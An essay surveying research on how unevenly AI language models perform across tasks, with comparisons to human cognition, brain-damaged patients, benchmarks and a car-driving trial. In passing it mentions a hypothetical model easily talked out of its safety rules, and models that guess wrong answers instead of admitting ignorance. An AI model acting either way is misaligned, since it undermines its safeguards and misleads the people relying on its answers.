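Researchers compared the circuits that language models use for five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as recalling a country's capital. If models had a single language region like the one in the brain, the circuits for formal tasks should have overlapped a great deal. The median overlap was 15% between two formal tasks, 11% between two functional ones, and 11% between a formal task and a functional one.

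The researchers then tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. On their scale, 1 means doing as well as the whole model and 0 means doing no better than with the altered input. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 when the circuit and the task were of different kinds. All these scores are low, but when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could do them, the formal tasks fell into the same group.

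The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Han and colleagues looked only at the most influential neurons. When they widened the selection from the top 0.1% to the top 5%, the overlap within domains fell from about four times the overlap across domains to 1.4 times. Hanna and colleagues' circuits had to include nearly everything a task needed, including parts that every task used. Models may therefore have specialised neurons as well as many shared components, although the studies also used different models and tasks.

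Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell arithmetic from ordinary text with 100% accuracy, even when the sums were in words. This alone does not show that arithmetic and language are separate abilities, because the classifier could also tell sums in words from sums in digits with 100% accuracy, and those are not usually considered separate abilities. School word problems fell on the language side. A model may handle "1 + 2" differently from a question about how many books John has, so success at one might not guarantee success at the other.

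### Damaged models and aphasic patients

Other researchers have damaged language models and compared the results directly with aphasia. For Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, the question was whether the models' symptoms occur in the same mixtures as patients' symptoms. They set a quarter or more of the weights in one component to zero, in five models with about a billion parameters each, and gave the models a text version of an aphasia test. Every symptom they looked for appeared, but the proportions were very different from those in AphasiaBank, a collection of speech recorded mostly from people with aphasia:

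| Symptom | AphasiaBank | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Wandering off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Getting stuck in repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |

In a smaller set that human experts had scored, 50 of 306 samples from people fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 samples from models did. The models may have repeated themselves partly because they always chose the most likely next word, but that would not explain why their samples so rarely showed signs of trouble finding words.

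The resemblance is closer for single words. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares how 88 patients and LLaVA, a model that can name pictures, named the same 175 pictures after the researchers added random noise to the model's weights. Pictures that were hard for the patients tended to be hard for the model too, with a correlation of 0.50 between their accuracies across pictures. Most types of error also tended to occur on the same pictures. The exceptions were real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words that do not resemble it.

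The researchers had predicted this, because LLaVA chooses words by meaning and never has to assemble their sounds. The prediction makes the result more convincing than a resemblance noticed afterwards. However, invented words that sounded like the right answer did match the patients' errors, even though they also seem to involve sound. The theory had made no clear prediction about them.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, used patients' data to build a formula that predicts the location of brain damage from a person's mix of errors. They applied it to a damaged LLaVA and compared the predicted injury with the real injuries of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. The match was better than chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions. But patients with similar errors tend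 to have similar injuries, and the formula relies on this. A match therefore shows mainly that the model's mix of errors resembles one that real patients produce. It doesn't show that a layer of the model corresponds to an area of the brain, and the researchers don't claim it does.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to induce particular types of aphasia in language models. People with Broca's aphasia speak in halting fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Eleven models were asked to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. The researchers switched off attention heads, components that carry information between words, until a classifier trained on patients' speech identified the intended type. Broca-like answers appeared in 15 of 22 attempts and Wernicke-like answers in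 17.

But the two sets of heads overlapped about three times as much as chance would predict. On new prompts, the same damage produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers, though it did make the models' language worse in general. Broca's aphasia in a patient persists when the topic changes, so the search had found damage that produced one Broca-like answer rather than a disorder.

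### Separate parts with even scores

Researchers often look for separate parts in a person or machine because its abilities are uneven. But the six models in Han and colleagues' study had fairly even abilities. On average, they got both versions of a problem right 81% of the time in physical reasoning and 85% in language, with the other two domains in between.

The choice of tasks explains some of this evenness. The researchers left out any task on which a model scored below 60%, and they added worked examples to most of the physical tasks because the models did too badly without them. Social reasoning was also lower, at 77%, in one of their supplementary averages. Even so, the models did well in all four domains while relying on largely different neurons for each, so separable mechanisms do not by themselves produce an uneven profile.

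GPT-2's scores were far more uneven. It got both versions right for 77% of the language problems but for only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones, where guessing would give 25%. It had never learned to do those tasks, whereas a person with a brain injury might lose the ability to reason but keep their language.

The study did not compare equally capable models with and without separate parts, so it can't show whether separation helps a model reason, as Mahowald and his colleagues suggested. Separation is more useful for predicting what a fault would do. If a later change to a model harmed mainly its physical-reasoning neurons, its grammar would probably stay as good as before, and users could not tell from its fluency that its physical reasoning had gone wrong.

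## Measuring how uneven a language model is against people

To find out how uneven a model is by human standards, researchers have to test people as well, because a percentage score depends on how hard the questions are. Han and colleagues' six models looked even because they got 81% of the physical problems right and 85% of the language ones. But if people would get 95% of those physical problems right and 60% of the language ones, the models would be worse than people at the physical problems and better at the language ones.

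### The jaggedness index

AI researchers use the word jaggedness for unevenness of this kind. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on it. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, calculate it as follows:

1. Choose a set of tasks. For each one, find people's average score, *μ*, and the standard deviation of their scores, *σ*.
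2. Convert the model's score, *x*, into a z-score, (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*. This is how many human standard deviations the model is above or below the average person.
3. Change any z-score above 3 to 3, and any below −3 to −3. Without this clipping, one task at which computers are vastly better than people could swamp all the others.
4. Take the standard deviation of the *N* clipped z-scores around their own average, *z̄*. The result is the jaggedness index, *J* = √[Σ(*z* − *z̄*)²/*N*].

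A model has a *J* of 0 if it is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below them. The highest possible value is 3, for a model with half its z-scores at 3 and half at −3.

The worked example in the paper has two tasks. One is AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest with a maximum score of 15, and the other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles about patterns of coloured squares. The z-scores are in brackets:

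| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: average and standard deviation | 6.24 and 3.5 | 64.2% and 22.8% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (2.29) | 75% (0.47) | 0.91 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro was better at both tasks but less jagged, because it improved much more on the visual puzzles.

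The tests' maximum scores affect these numbers. Full marks would give a model a z-score of 2.50 on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with perfect scores on both would still have a *J* of 0.47. Clipping z-scores at 3 can instead make *J* too low. A model that was 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 30 above them at another would get 3 for both, and a *J* of 0. As models improve, *J* may therefore fall only because their scores have reached the top of the scale.

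The choice of people to compare the models with matters even more. The AIME figures come from students who had qualified for the contest, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 figures come from a general sample. Most adults would probably solve hardly any AIME problems, so both models would get the maximum z-score of 3 in mathematics if measured against them. Their *J* would then rise by more than a third on average, to 2.01 and 1.27.

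Morris and colleagues use these two benchmarks only to illustrate the method and don't endorse them. They suggest researchers could take tasks from theories of human cognition, lists of practical skills such as coding, or records of what people use AI for. A list based on human cognition has a manageable ten to twenty categories, but it may leave out things that only machines can do.

*J* also loses information, as any single number does. Two models could have the same *J* even if one is very persuasive but often wrong about facts and the other is good at hacking but easy to talk out of its safety rules, although they pose different risks. *J* also doesn't show which questions within a test a model gets wrong. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out that two systems can have the same average score when one fails only the hardest problems and the other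 only trivial ones.

Their remedy is to plot success against difficulty and measure how widely a model's successes are spread along the curve. They count a model as more general if the spread is smaller. Taken literally, their formula can penalize more capable models. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder has a spread of 9.1, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 20 and nothing harder has a spread of 25.8, so the second counts as only about a third as general. The basic point about averages stands, but this measure needs some adjustment for overall ability.

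### How jagged people are

The average of a large group of people has a z-score of 0 on every task, and so a *J* of 0, but no individual is like that. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people are uneven too, which is why they chose a group as their baseline. They don't calculate *J* for individuals, but the spread of one person's scores around their own average gives a rough answer. (The calculation here is not theirs.)

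If people's scores on *N* tests all correlate at *r*, the expected value of *J*² for one person is (1 − *r*)(*N* − 1)/*N*. For two tests that correlate at 0.4, this is 0.6 × 1/2, or 0.3, so a typical *J* is about 0.55. For ten tests with the same correlation, a typical *J* is about 0.73, so *J* values from two tests and from ten are not comparable.

If the scores follow the bell curve, about 0.6% of people would have a *J* of at least 1.50 on two such tests, and nearly 10% would have a *J* of at least 0.91. A person as jagged as Gemini 2.5 Pro would be very unusual, but one as jagged as Gemini 3 Pro would not be especially unusual.

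This comparison is only illustrative. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and a different pair could easily make the newer model look more jagged than the older one. The formula also assumes that the same people took both tests. Contest entrants took one and a general sample took the other, so there is no correlation between the tests to put into the formula, and a standard deviation among young mathematicians isn't comparable to one among ordinary adults. Luck probably also affects the human scores more, because each entrant sits the contest once, whereas the model's score of 13.20 must be an average of several attempts, since the contest awards only whole points.

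A fair test would be to give the same ten or twenty tasks to a model and to a representative sample of adults, then see where the model's *J* falls in the distribution of theirs.

### A general factor across models

There is far more evidence on whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it. Krakauer cites a study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which the figure was about 66%. Both figures are higher than the 40–60% usual for people.

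It is tempting to conclude that language models are more even than people, but a factor across models says very little about how even any one of them is. Imagine three models with these z-scores, measured against people:

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Model B | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Model C | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Ability at mathematics and ability at visual puzzles correlate perfectly across the models, so one factor explains all the variance. Yet every model is four human standard deviations better at mathematics than at visual puzzles. A correlation depends only on how the models differ from one another, so a weakness they all share doesn't affect it.

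A strong factor does imply that the models are uneven in similar ways. If ten benchmarks correlate at 0.75 across models, and we measure each model against the average model instead of the average person, the formula for *J* gives about 0.47, which is lower than the 0.73 for a person measured against other people. A user who knows one model's weak spots can therefore guess another's fairly well, but would have to compare the models with people to learn how large those weaknesses are.

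Krakauer also measured how much of the factor comes from models improving over time. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of five benchmarks. When he removed a straight-line trend over time, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%, so general progress strengthens the factor but accounts for only part of it.

Model size is another likely source. Developers sell small and large models at the same time, and the large ones are usually better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that when researchers apply methods designed for people to language models, the dominant factor they find is mostly a proxy for size. His own statistical model, which accounts for size separately, did not produce the dominant factor and fitted the scores better for its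 complexity than the usual kind of factor model. If he is right, the factor mainly shows that a larger model will probably beat a smaller one at both coding and visual puzzles, not that either model is equally good at both.

The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that the first component of scores on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among the four released from September 2024 onwards. Scores from four models can have at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated, and by chance it will usually explain more.

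A firmer comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models from each period. In it, the share fell from 92% for the earlier models to 77% for those released between April and September 2024. Krakauer thinks developers had begun to specialise, for example by training models intensively on code. That is plausible, but seven models is still a small number, and higher scores could also explain the fall. The average score had risen from 59% to 80%, so the later models may have had less room to differ, and correlations fall when test-takers are more alike.

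After removing the first component, he found that the remaining scores correlated at −0.24 on average, which he interprets as a sign of trade-offs, such as knowledge at the expense of coding. Most of this negative correlation probably results from the arithmetic of removing the component. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to a component, removing it leaves each model with five numbers that add up to roughly zero, and such numbers have to correlate at about −1/4 on average, whatever the models are like. The pairs that still correlated positively are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), so these pairs may share something beyond general progress.

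### People and models on the same tests

Haznitrama and colleagues compared models with people more directly, using NeuroCognition, a set of three tests adapted from neuropsychology. They gave the tests to ten models, most of them from 2025, and to a few people. One test was the card-sorting task that H.M. did well on, in which the rule changes without warning. Another was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern.

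The remaining test measures spatial working memory. The computer hides a token in one of eight boxes, and the player opens boxes one at a time to find it. The token then moves to a box that hasn't held it before, and the game continues until every box has held the token. Reopening a box already found empty during the same search is a mistake, and so is opening one that has already held the token. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the ratio of mistakes to valid guesses. A player who finds all eight tokens but makes 10 mistakes in 50 valid guesses scores 0.8. The hard version has twelve boxes and two tokens.

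Language models have no access to earlier turns unless someone supplies them, so the researchers gave the models a full list of past moves each time. Eleven people played both with and without such a list. Their average score was 0.90 without it and 0.98 with it, and all of them blamed their mistakes on forgetting. Several models scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures even though they had the list. The researchers conclude that models have trouble using the information they are given, whereas people have trouble remembering it.

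This conclusion is convincing for people, because the same people improved when they no longer had to remember, but it is less certain for the models. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures, although the text contained no new information. When the whole game was in text, the best models did as well as people or better. It seems those models could use the information but had trouble reading it from a picture. The researchers separate reading errors, such as naming a box that doesn't exist, from errors in keeping track of the game, and the stronger models mostly made the second type. But a model that misreads which box it has just opened will also lose track of the game.

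Giving the models an automatic summary of the game at every turn made no significant difference to their scores for finding tokens either.

The models did better on matrices made of letters and symbols than on matrices made of pictures. People did much worse on the text version, averaging 43% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 81% for pictures in an earlier study of other participants. An overall score would therefore depend heavily on how many questions of each type the test contained.

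Only nine people took the text version, and their scores varied so much that the true average could be between about 30% and 56%. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5, which scored 54%, is better than people at these questions. Grok 4 Fast, which scored 69%, probably is better, at least compared with people like these. All the participants were young adults, and on average they had a fair amount of experience with such tests.

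The models did best on card sorting. The weaker ones still had trouble when the cards were pictures, and sometimes went back to a rule already shown to be wrong. K.M., the patient with frontal-lobe damage, made the same kind of mistake, but a model might make it only because it misread a card.

The researchers also compared which versions of the memory and card-sorting tests were hardest for people and for each model. People mostly agreed with one another, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's order of difficulty matched people's just as well (0.79) and GPT-5's nearly as well (0.72). For the other eight models, the correlation was around zero or negative, and they tended to do relatively well where people did badly. The individual figures are imprecise because there were only ten versions to rank, but at least two models seem to have combined strong overall performance with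 an order of difficulty similar to people's.

Scores on NeuroCognition are related to the general factor. The ten models' average scores on it correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks, so even tests chosen to find unusual weaknesses put the models in mostly the same order as the standard benchmarks did.

### Current models with similar overall scores

The models in these studies are now about a year old or more. The main evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, two organisations that test models regularly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee also gives scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of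 170 in mathematics, but despite its higher overall score, it scored 164 in software engineering, compared with 167 for Fable 5.1.

Differences can be much larger on a measure that contributes little to the total. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on facts from fields such as law, health and business, and lets them decline to answer. Its guessing rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, including those it declines. A model that always admits when it doesn't know scores 0%.

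The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered 22% wrongly. That leaves 10% that it declined or got partly right, and a guessing rate of 22/32, or 69%. The same reasoning fills in most of this table:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate |
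|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |

In this table, the models that know more facts guess more often, although the bundle assumption might lead readers to expect the most knowledgeable model to be the best at recognising what it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest guessing rate, 4%, but is well behind the leaders overall. A high guessing rate doesn't show whether a model can't tell what it knows, or can tell but has learned to answer anyway.

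Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are the clearest example of how a total score can hide unevenness. They scored 60 and 59 respectively on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But when they don't know a fact, Carbon gives a wrong answer about one time in nine and Opus 5.5 about half the time. Avoiding such guesses counts for only 5% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the index is a simple weighted average, this gap of about 39 percentage points changes the total by only about 2 points, and without it Opus 5.5 would be slightly ahead.

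The newest leading models also have different strengths. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 overall, in factual accuracy and in physics, but beat it at building interactive 3D scenes and in a robotics test.

None of these scores can go into the formula for *J*, because they compare models with other models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) note that benchmark developers often base difficulty on what earlier AI systems could do rather than on human ability. Hong and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving models real tasks from their own workplace, such as graphic design and planning research, and marking the results as they would a colleague's. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) later tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met the standard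 expected of an employee.

This human standard is demanding because it compares a single model with whichever Epoch employee normally does each task. A good graphic designer might also fail at planning a research project. To find out whether the models are more uneven than Epoch's staff, someone would have to test the staff on one another's jobs.

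## Whether AI unevenness differs in kind from human variation

A language model could be far more uneven than any of Epoch's staff and still be uneven in the same way, just as a very tall person differs from other people only in height. Many researchers think the difference goes deeper. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, reports their view that AI is something completely different from human intelligence, far better at some tasks and far worse at others. But large gaps in both directions are still a matter of size, which the jaggedness index already measures. A difference in kind should also show up in the answers to four other questions:

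1. People who are good at one task are usually good at similar ones. Are models?
2. Healthy adults almost never fail certain easy tasks. Do models fail them?
3. Does a small change to a task turn success into failure more often for models than for people?
4. Do the gaps have different causes?

### Predicting one skill from a similar one

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that AI unevenness differs in kind from human variation, because a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but a model's does not. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives an example in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. When a programmer points out a bug, the model fixes it but introduces a second one, and when the programmer points that out, the model brings back the first. Sutskever thinks that models "generalize dramatically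 worse than people", meaning that less of what they learn carries over to new situations.

Mitchell's claim is too strong, because a model that beats others on one benchmark will probably beat them on the rest. But predictions based on how abilities go together in people often fail, because every model might be bad at something that all good human programmers can do.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) note in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that people struggle to predict what a model can do, but that researchers have made good progress in training other AI systems to predict it. If these systems can predict a model's failures, the failures must follow some pattern, even if people don't see it.

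### Easy tasks and small changes

Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web app for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. None could do it reliably. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but they often set up impossible positions, such as one where it was White's turn although Black's king was already in check. When the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, repeated feedback, it kept trying the same approach and did not check the positions with the chess software it had already loaded.

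Mineault and colleagues call this failure "alien". Most people couldn't compose a checkmate either, but a person who could program the board would normally make sure that the puzzles worked. *The Jagged Peaks and Valleys of AI Intelligence* has a simpler example, in which chatbots struggled with whether to walk or drive to a car repair shop 50 metres away. Nearly any adult would realise that the car has to get there too.

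Some people also fail tasks that nearly everyone else can do. D.F. could not tell a square from an oblong, and Edward cannot recognise faces. In people, we look for an injury or a lifelong disorder to explain such a gap, but a model can have one when nothing has gone wrong with it. Healthy people also fail in surprising ways. Fewer than one in ten solve Wason's abstract card problem, which a very short computer program could solve every time. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes a similar point about optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

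Mitchell's main example of a small change is a school arithmetic problem that researchers at Apple altered. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect how many there are. A model that subtracts the five smaller ones gets 185. In 2025 the researchers reported that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this one.

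Those models are now out of date, and people are also sensitive to small changes, as Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on lives saved and lost showed. To show a difference in kind, researchers would have to give people and models the same altered problems and find that models failed on changes that hardly affected people. The kiwi problem may contain such a change, but its results come only from models.

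### Where the gaps come from

The causes of unevenness in people and in AI models are easier to tell apart. People differ in their genes and experience, but they all have human bodies and nearly all grow up among other people. Models learn from whatever data and training tasks their developers choose.

Mineault and colleagues attribute AI's uneven abilities to gaps in its training data. Models learn mostly from text and images made by people, which record what people did but seldom how they thought. For example, someone who notices a mistake and quietly changes their plan leaves little trace online. The researchers call the missing abilities "cognitive dark matter" and include among them monitoring one's own work, changing strategy, learning throughout life and understanding other people.

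They also looked at the 37 benchmarks that developers had used to present three leading models, and found that hardly any tested such abilities. This result is partly circular, because they sorted abilities by how much AI research had explored them, and rarely explored abilities are bound to have few benchmarks. It still helps explain why developers might overlook these weaknesses.

Reinforcement learning is a second cause. A model attempts a problem, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Sutskever suspects that companies also design training tasks to resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a gifted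 classmate who practised for 100 hours.

The comparison suggests a difference of degree, since people can overspecialise too. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that training on checkable rewards may increase jaggedness, but as something to investigate. Some gains carry over to other tasks. For example, training in mathematical reasoning seems to have made models less sensitive to whether a gamble was worded as a gain or a loss.

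If checkable rewards are an important cause, models should be weaker where success depends on judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports similar results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

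The scoring result is the most informative of these because it includes a human comparison. Reviewers reject many papers by human researchers, and many evaluations designed by people would probably be useless too. To measure the gap, researchers would need to grade people's and models' work together without knowing which was which.

Mitchell adds a third cause, that models have no body, no drives of their own and nothing they care about. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions let people judge whether they are on the right track long before they see the outcome, and he isn't sure models can learn this from text.

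The case shows that a person can also do well on tests and badly in life, but it is weak evidence about what models lack, because the man had grown up with emotions and then lost them. A model that never had them might learn to make decisions in some other way. Karmiloff-Smith and Thomas raised the same objection to treating children with developmental disorders like injured adults.

### Longer tasks

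Mineault and colleagues also found a difference that has lasted through several generations of models. A model with a 99% chance of getting each step right would complete a 69-step task half the time (0.99⁶⁹ = 0.50), but a 690-step task only once in a thousand attempts. Anyone who notices and corrects mistakes along the way should do better.

The researchers fitted curves to METR's data on how often people and models complete tasks of different lengths. The table shows what those curves imply for a task ten times as long as one that the person or model completes half the time:

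| | Chance of completing the longer task |
|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure at each step | 0.1% |
| Models since GPT-4 | about 4% |
| People | about 20% |

Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of tasks that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the curve relating success rate to task length hardly changed shape. Mineault and colleagues think people do better on long tasks because they monitor their own work.

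Another possible explanation is that the human curve combines many people, whereas each model has its own curve. If half the testers could do every task and the other half could do none, the group would succeed 50% of the time at every task length, even if nobody corrected a mistake. A fair comparison would need a curve for each person.

### Unequal test conditions

Some gaps between people and models come from the way researchers test them. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man by the doors holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the words in between. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and his colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models did. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes how Andrew Lampinen re-examined this comparison. The people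 had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, and they handled deeper nesting than the human experiment had included.

Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failure always means a missing ability. A model can also fail because it gets too little computation to use an ability it has. One experimental model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few internal steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

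It can be hard to tell which of a task's demands are incidental. Models did well on letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but Mitchell and Martha Lewis found that they did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet. Taylor Webb and his colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly without software tools. If counting is a separate skill, the models may still have been able to reason by analogy. A user gets a wrong answer either way, but knowing the cause could suggest a remedy, such as giving the model a tool that counts.

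*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* recommends giving people and machines the same limitations. One image-recognition network labelled a pattern of noise as a crossword puzzle. This seems less absurd given that the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose among labels from the same list, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* questions their analysis, but its re-analysis of the data still found agreement above chance.

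Other gaps remain after such adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching or whether one enclosed the other, but they performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The networks had only two possible answers, as people did, and poor resolution did not explain the result. These networks did lack an ability, although the result doesn't apply to today's language models, which have a different design.

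### A matter of viewpoint

The essay *Intelligence Is Jagged* argues that people have strengths and weaknesses too, but in different areas. A model may be unable to write an excellent novel, but no person can write structured data fast enough to do a web server's job. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* imagines plotting the limits of human and model ability on the same chart, and concludes that the two lines would cross everywhere. Morris and colleagues themselves call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric", because they count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people.

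This is a good reason not to treat the human profile as the natural one, but the profiles differ by the same amount whichever one we take as the standard.

The argument has more force against three of the four questions at the start of this section, because those questions depend on people's judgments about which tasks are similar or easy and which changes are small. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of images that researchers have altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that image-recognition networks then mislabel. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues found that the networks were responding consistently to features that people can't see, so a change that was tiny for a person was large for the network.

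Only the question about causes avoids this problem, and its answer is clear, because no person acquires abilities the way a model does. But a different origin doesn't make an ability less real. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks a skill if it doesn't use the human method. Claude didn't add 36 and 59 the way schools teach, but its method still counts as addition if it works for new sums, unlike a memorised table of answers.

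The causes of AI unevenness therefore differ in kind from those of human variation. The gaps themselves seem to differ mainly in size and in which abilities they affect, though better tests could change that judgement.

### Models as savants

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some tasks and fall short at others. The comparison is useful in one respect, because a model's best skill is as poor a guide to its other abilities as FB's skill with dates was to his.

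The comparison is misleading in other ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that many autistic people object to the label because it encourages a stereotype. A model that can't do something has usually never learned it, so there is no injury or disorder to investigate. Most savants have one outstanding skill, while the leading models have many.

Because FB is a person, we know a good deal about his abilities before testing him, for example that he can follow instructions and hold a conversation. We cannot assume that a model has the abilities people normally share.

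FB is also only one person. Suppose 1,000 clinics each employ a clerk, and 1% of the clerks misread a certain type of form. About ten clinics will have the problem, and clerks elsewhere may notice it. If the clinics instead use copies of one model that misreads the form, all 1,000 will make the same mistake, and a second copy is unlikely to catch it.

Findings about a savant may hold for decades, but an AI model's next version may have different strengths and weaknesses. Gemini, for example, went from below the human average on visual puzzles to above it in a single release.

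### A driving test

In September 2026, tech workers in San Francisco connected language models to a real Toyota Corolla. Slashdot's *Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (2026) stresses that these were general-purpose models, not systems built for driving. According to Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* (2026), four models tried to steer round a course of cones in an empty car park. The car moved very slowly, and a person sat behind the wheel in case of trouble. GPT-6 Astra finished the course, but Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

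Almost any licensed driver can steer slowly round cones, but some of the strongest models of late 2026 still couldn't. If an experienced driver couldn't do it, we would suspect illness or poor eyesight and worry about their other abilities. Fable 5.1's failure gives no such reason to doubt its ability to program, which developers train and test separately. It also doesn't show that AI can't drive, because Waymo's purpose-built taxis already carry passengers.

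The result also doesn't show what went wrong. A model might misjudge the positions of the cones, choose the wrong steering angle or answer too late. Researchers could separate delay from the other two causes by using a simulator that pauses while the model works out its next move. If Fable 5.1 then finished the course, delay would be the likely problem. They could also let it practise, since Mineault and colleagues note that teenagers need about a dozen hours to learn to drive.

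GPT-6 Astra's success should be interpreted with equal caution. A person who drives well round cones can probably learn to drive in traffic, because they already understand pedestrians and know what a red light means. GPT-6 Astra may know these things too, but a slow drive through an empty car park didn't test whether it could use that knowledge quickly enough in traffic. One version's result is also a poor guide to another's, since OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same course.

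### Inferring one ability from another

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that people should neither dismiss a model's general intelligence because of one bizarre mistake nor infer broad abilities from one success, such as a high IQ score. As with WB, one result can still refute a universal claim. The drive refutes the claim that every general-purpose model fails at steering a car.

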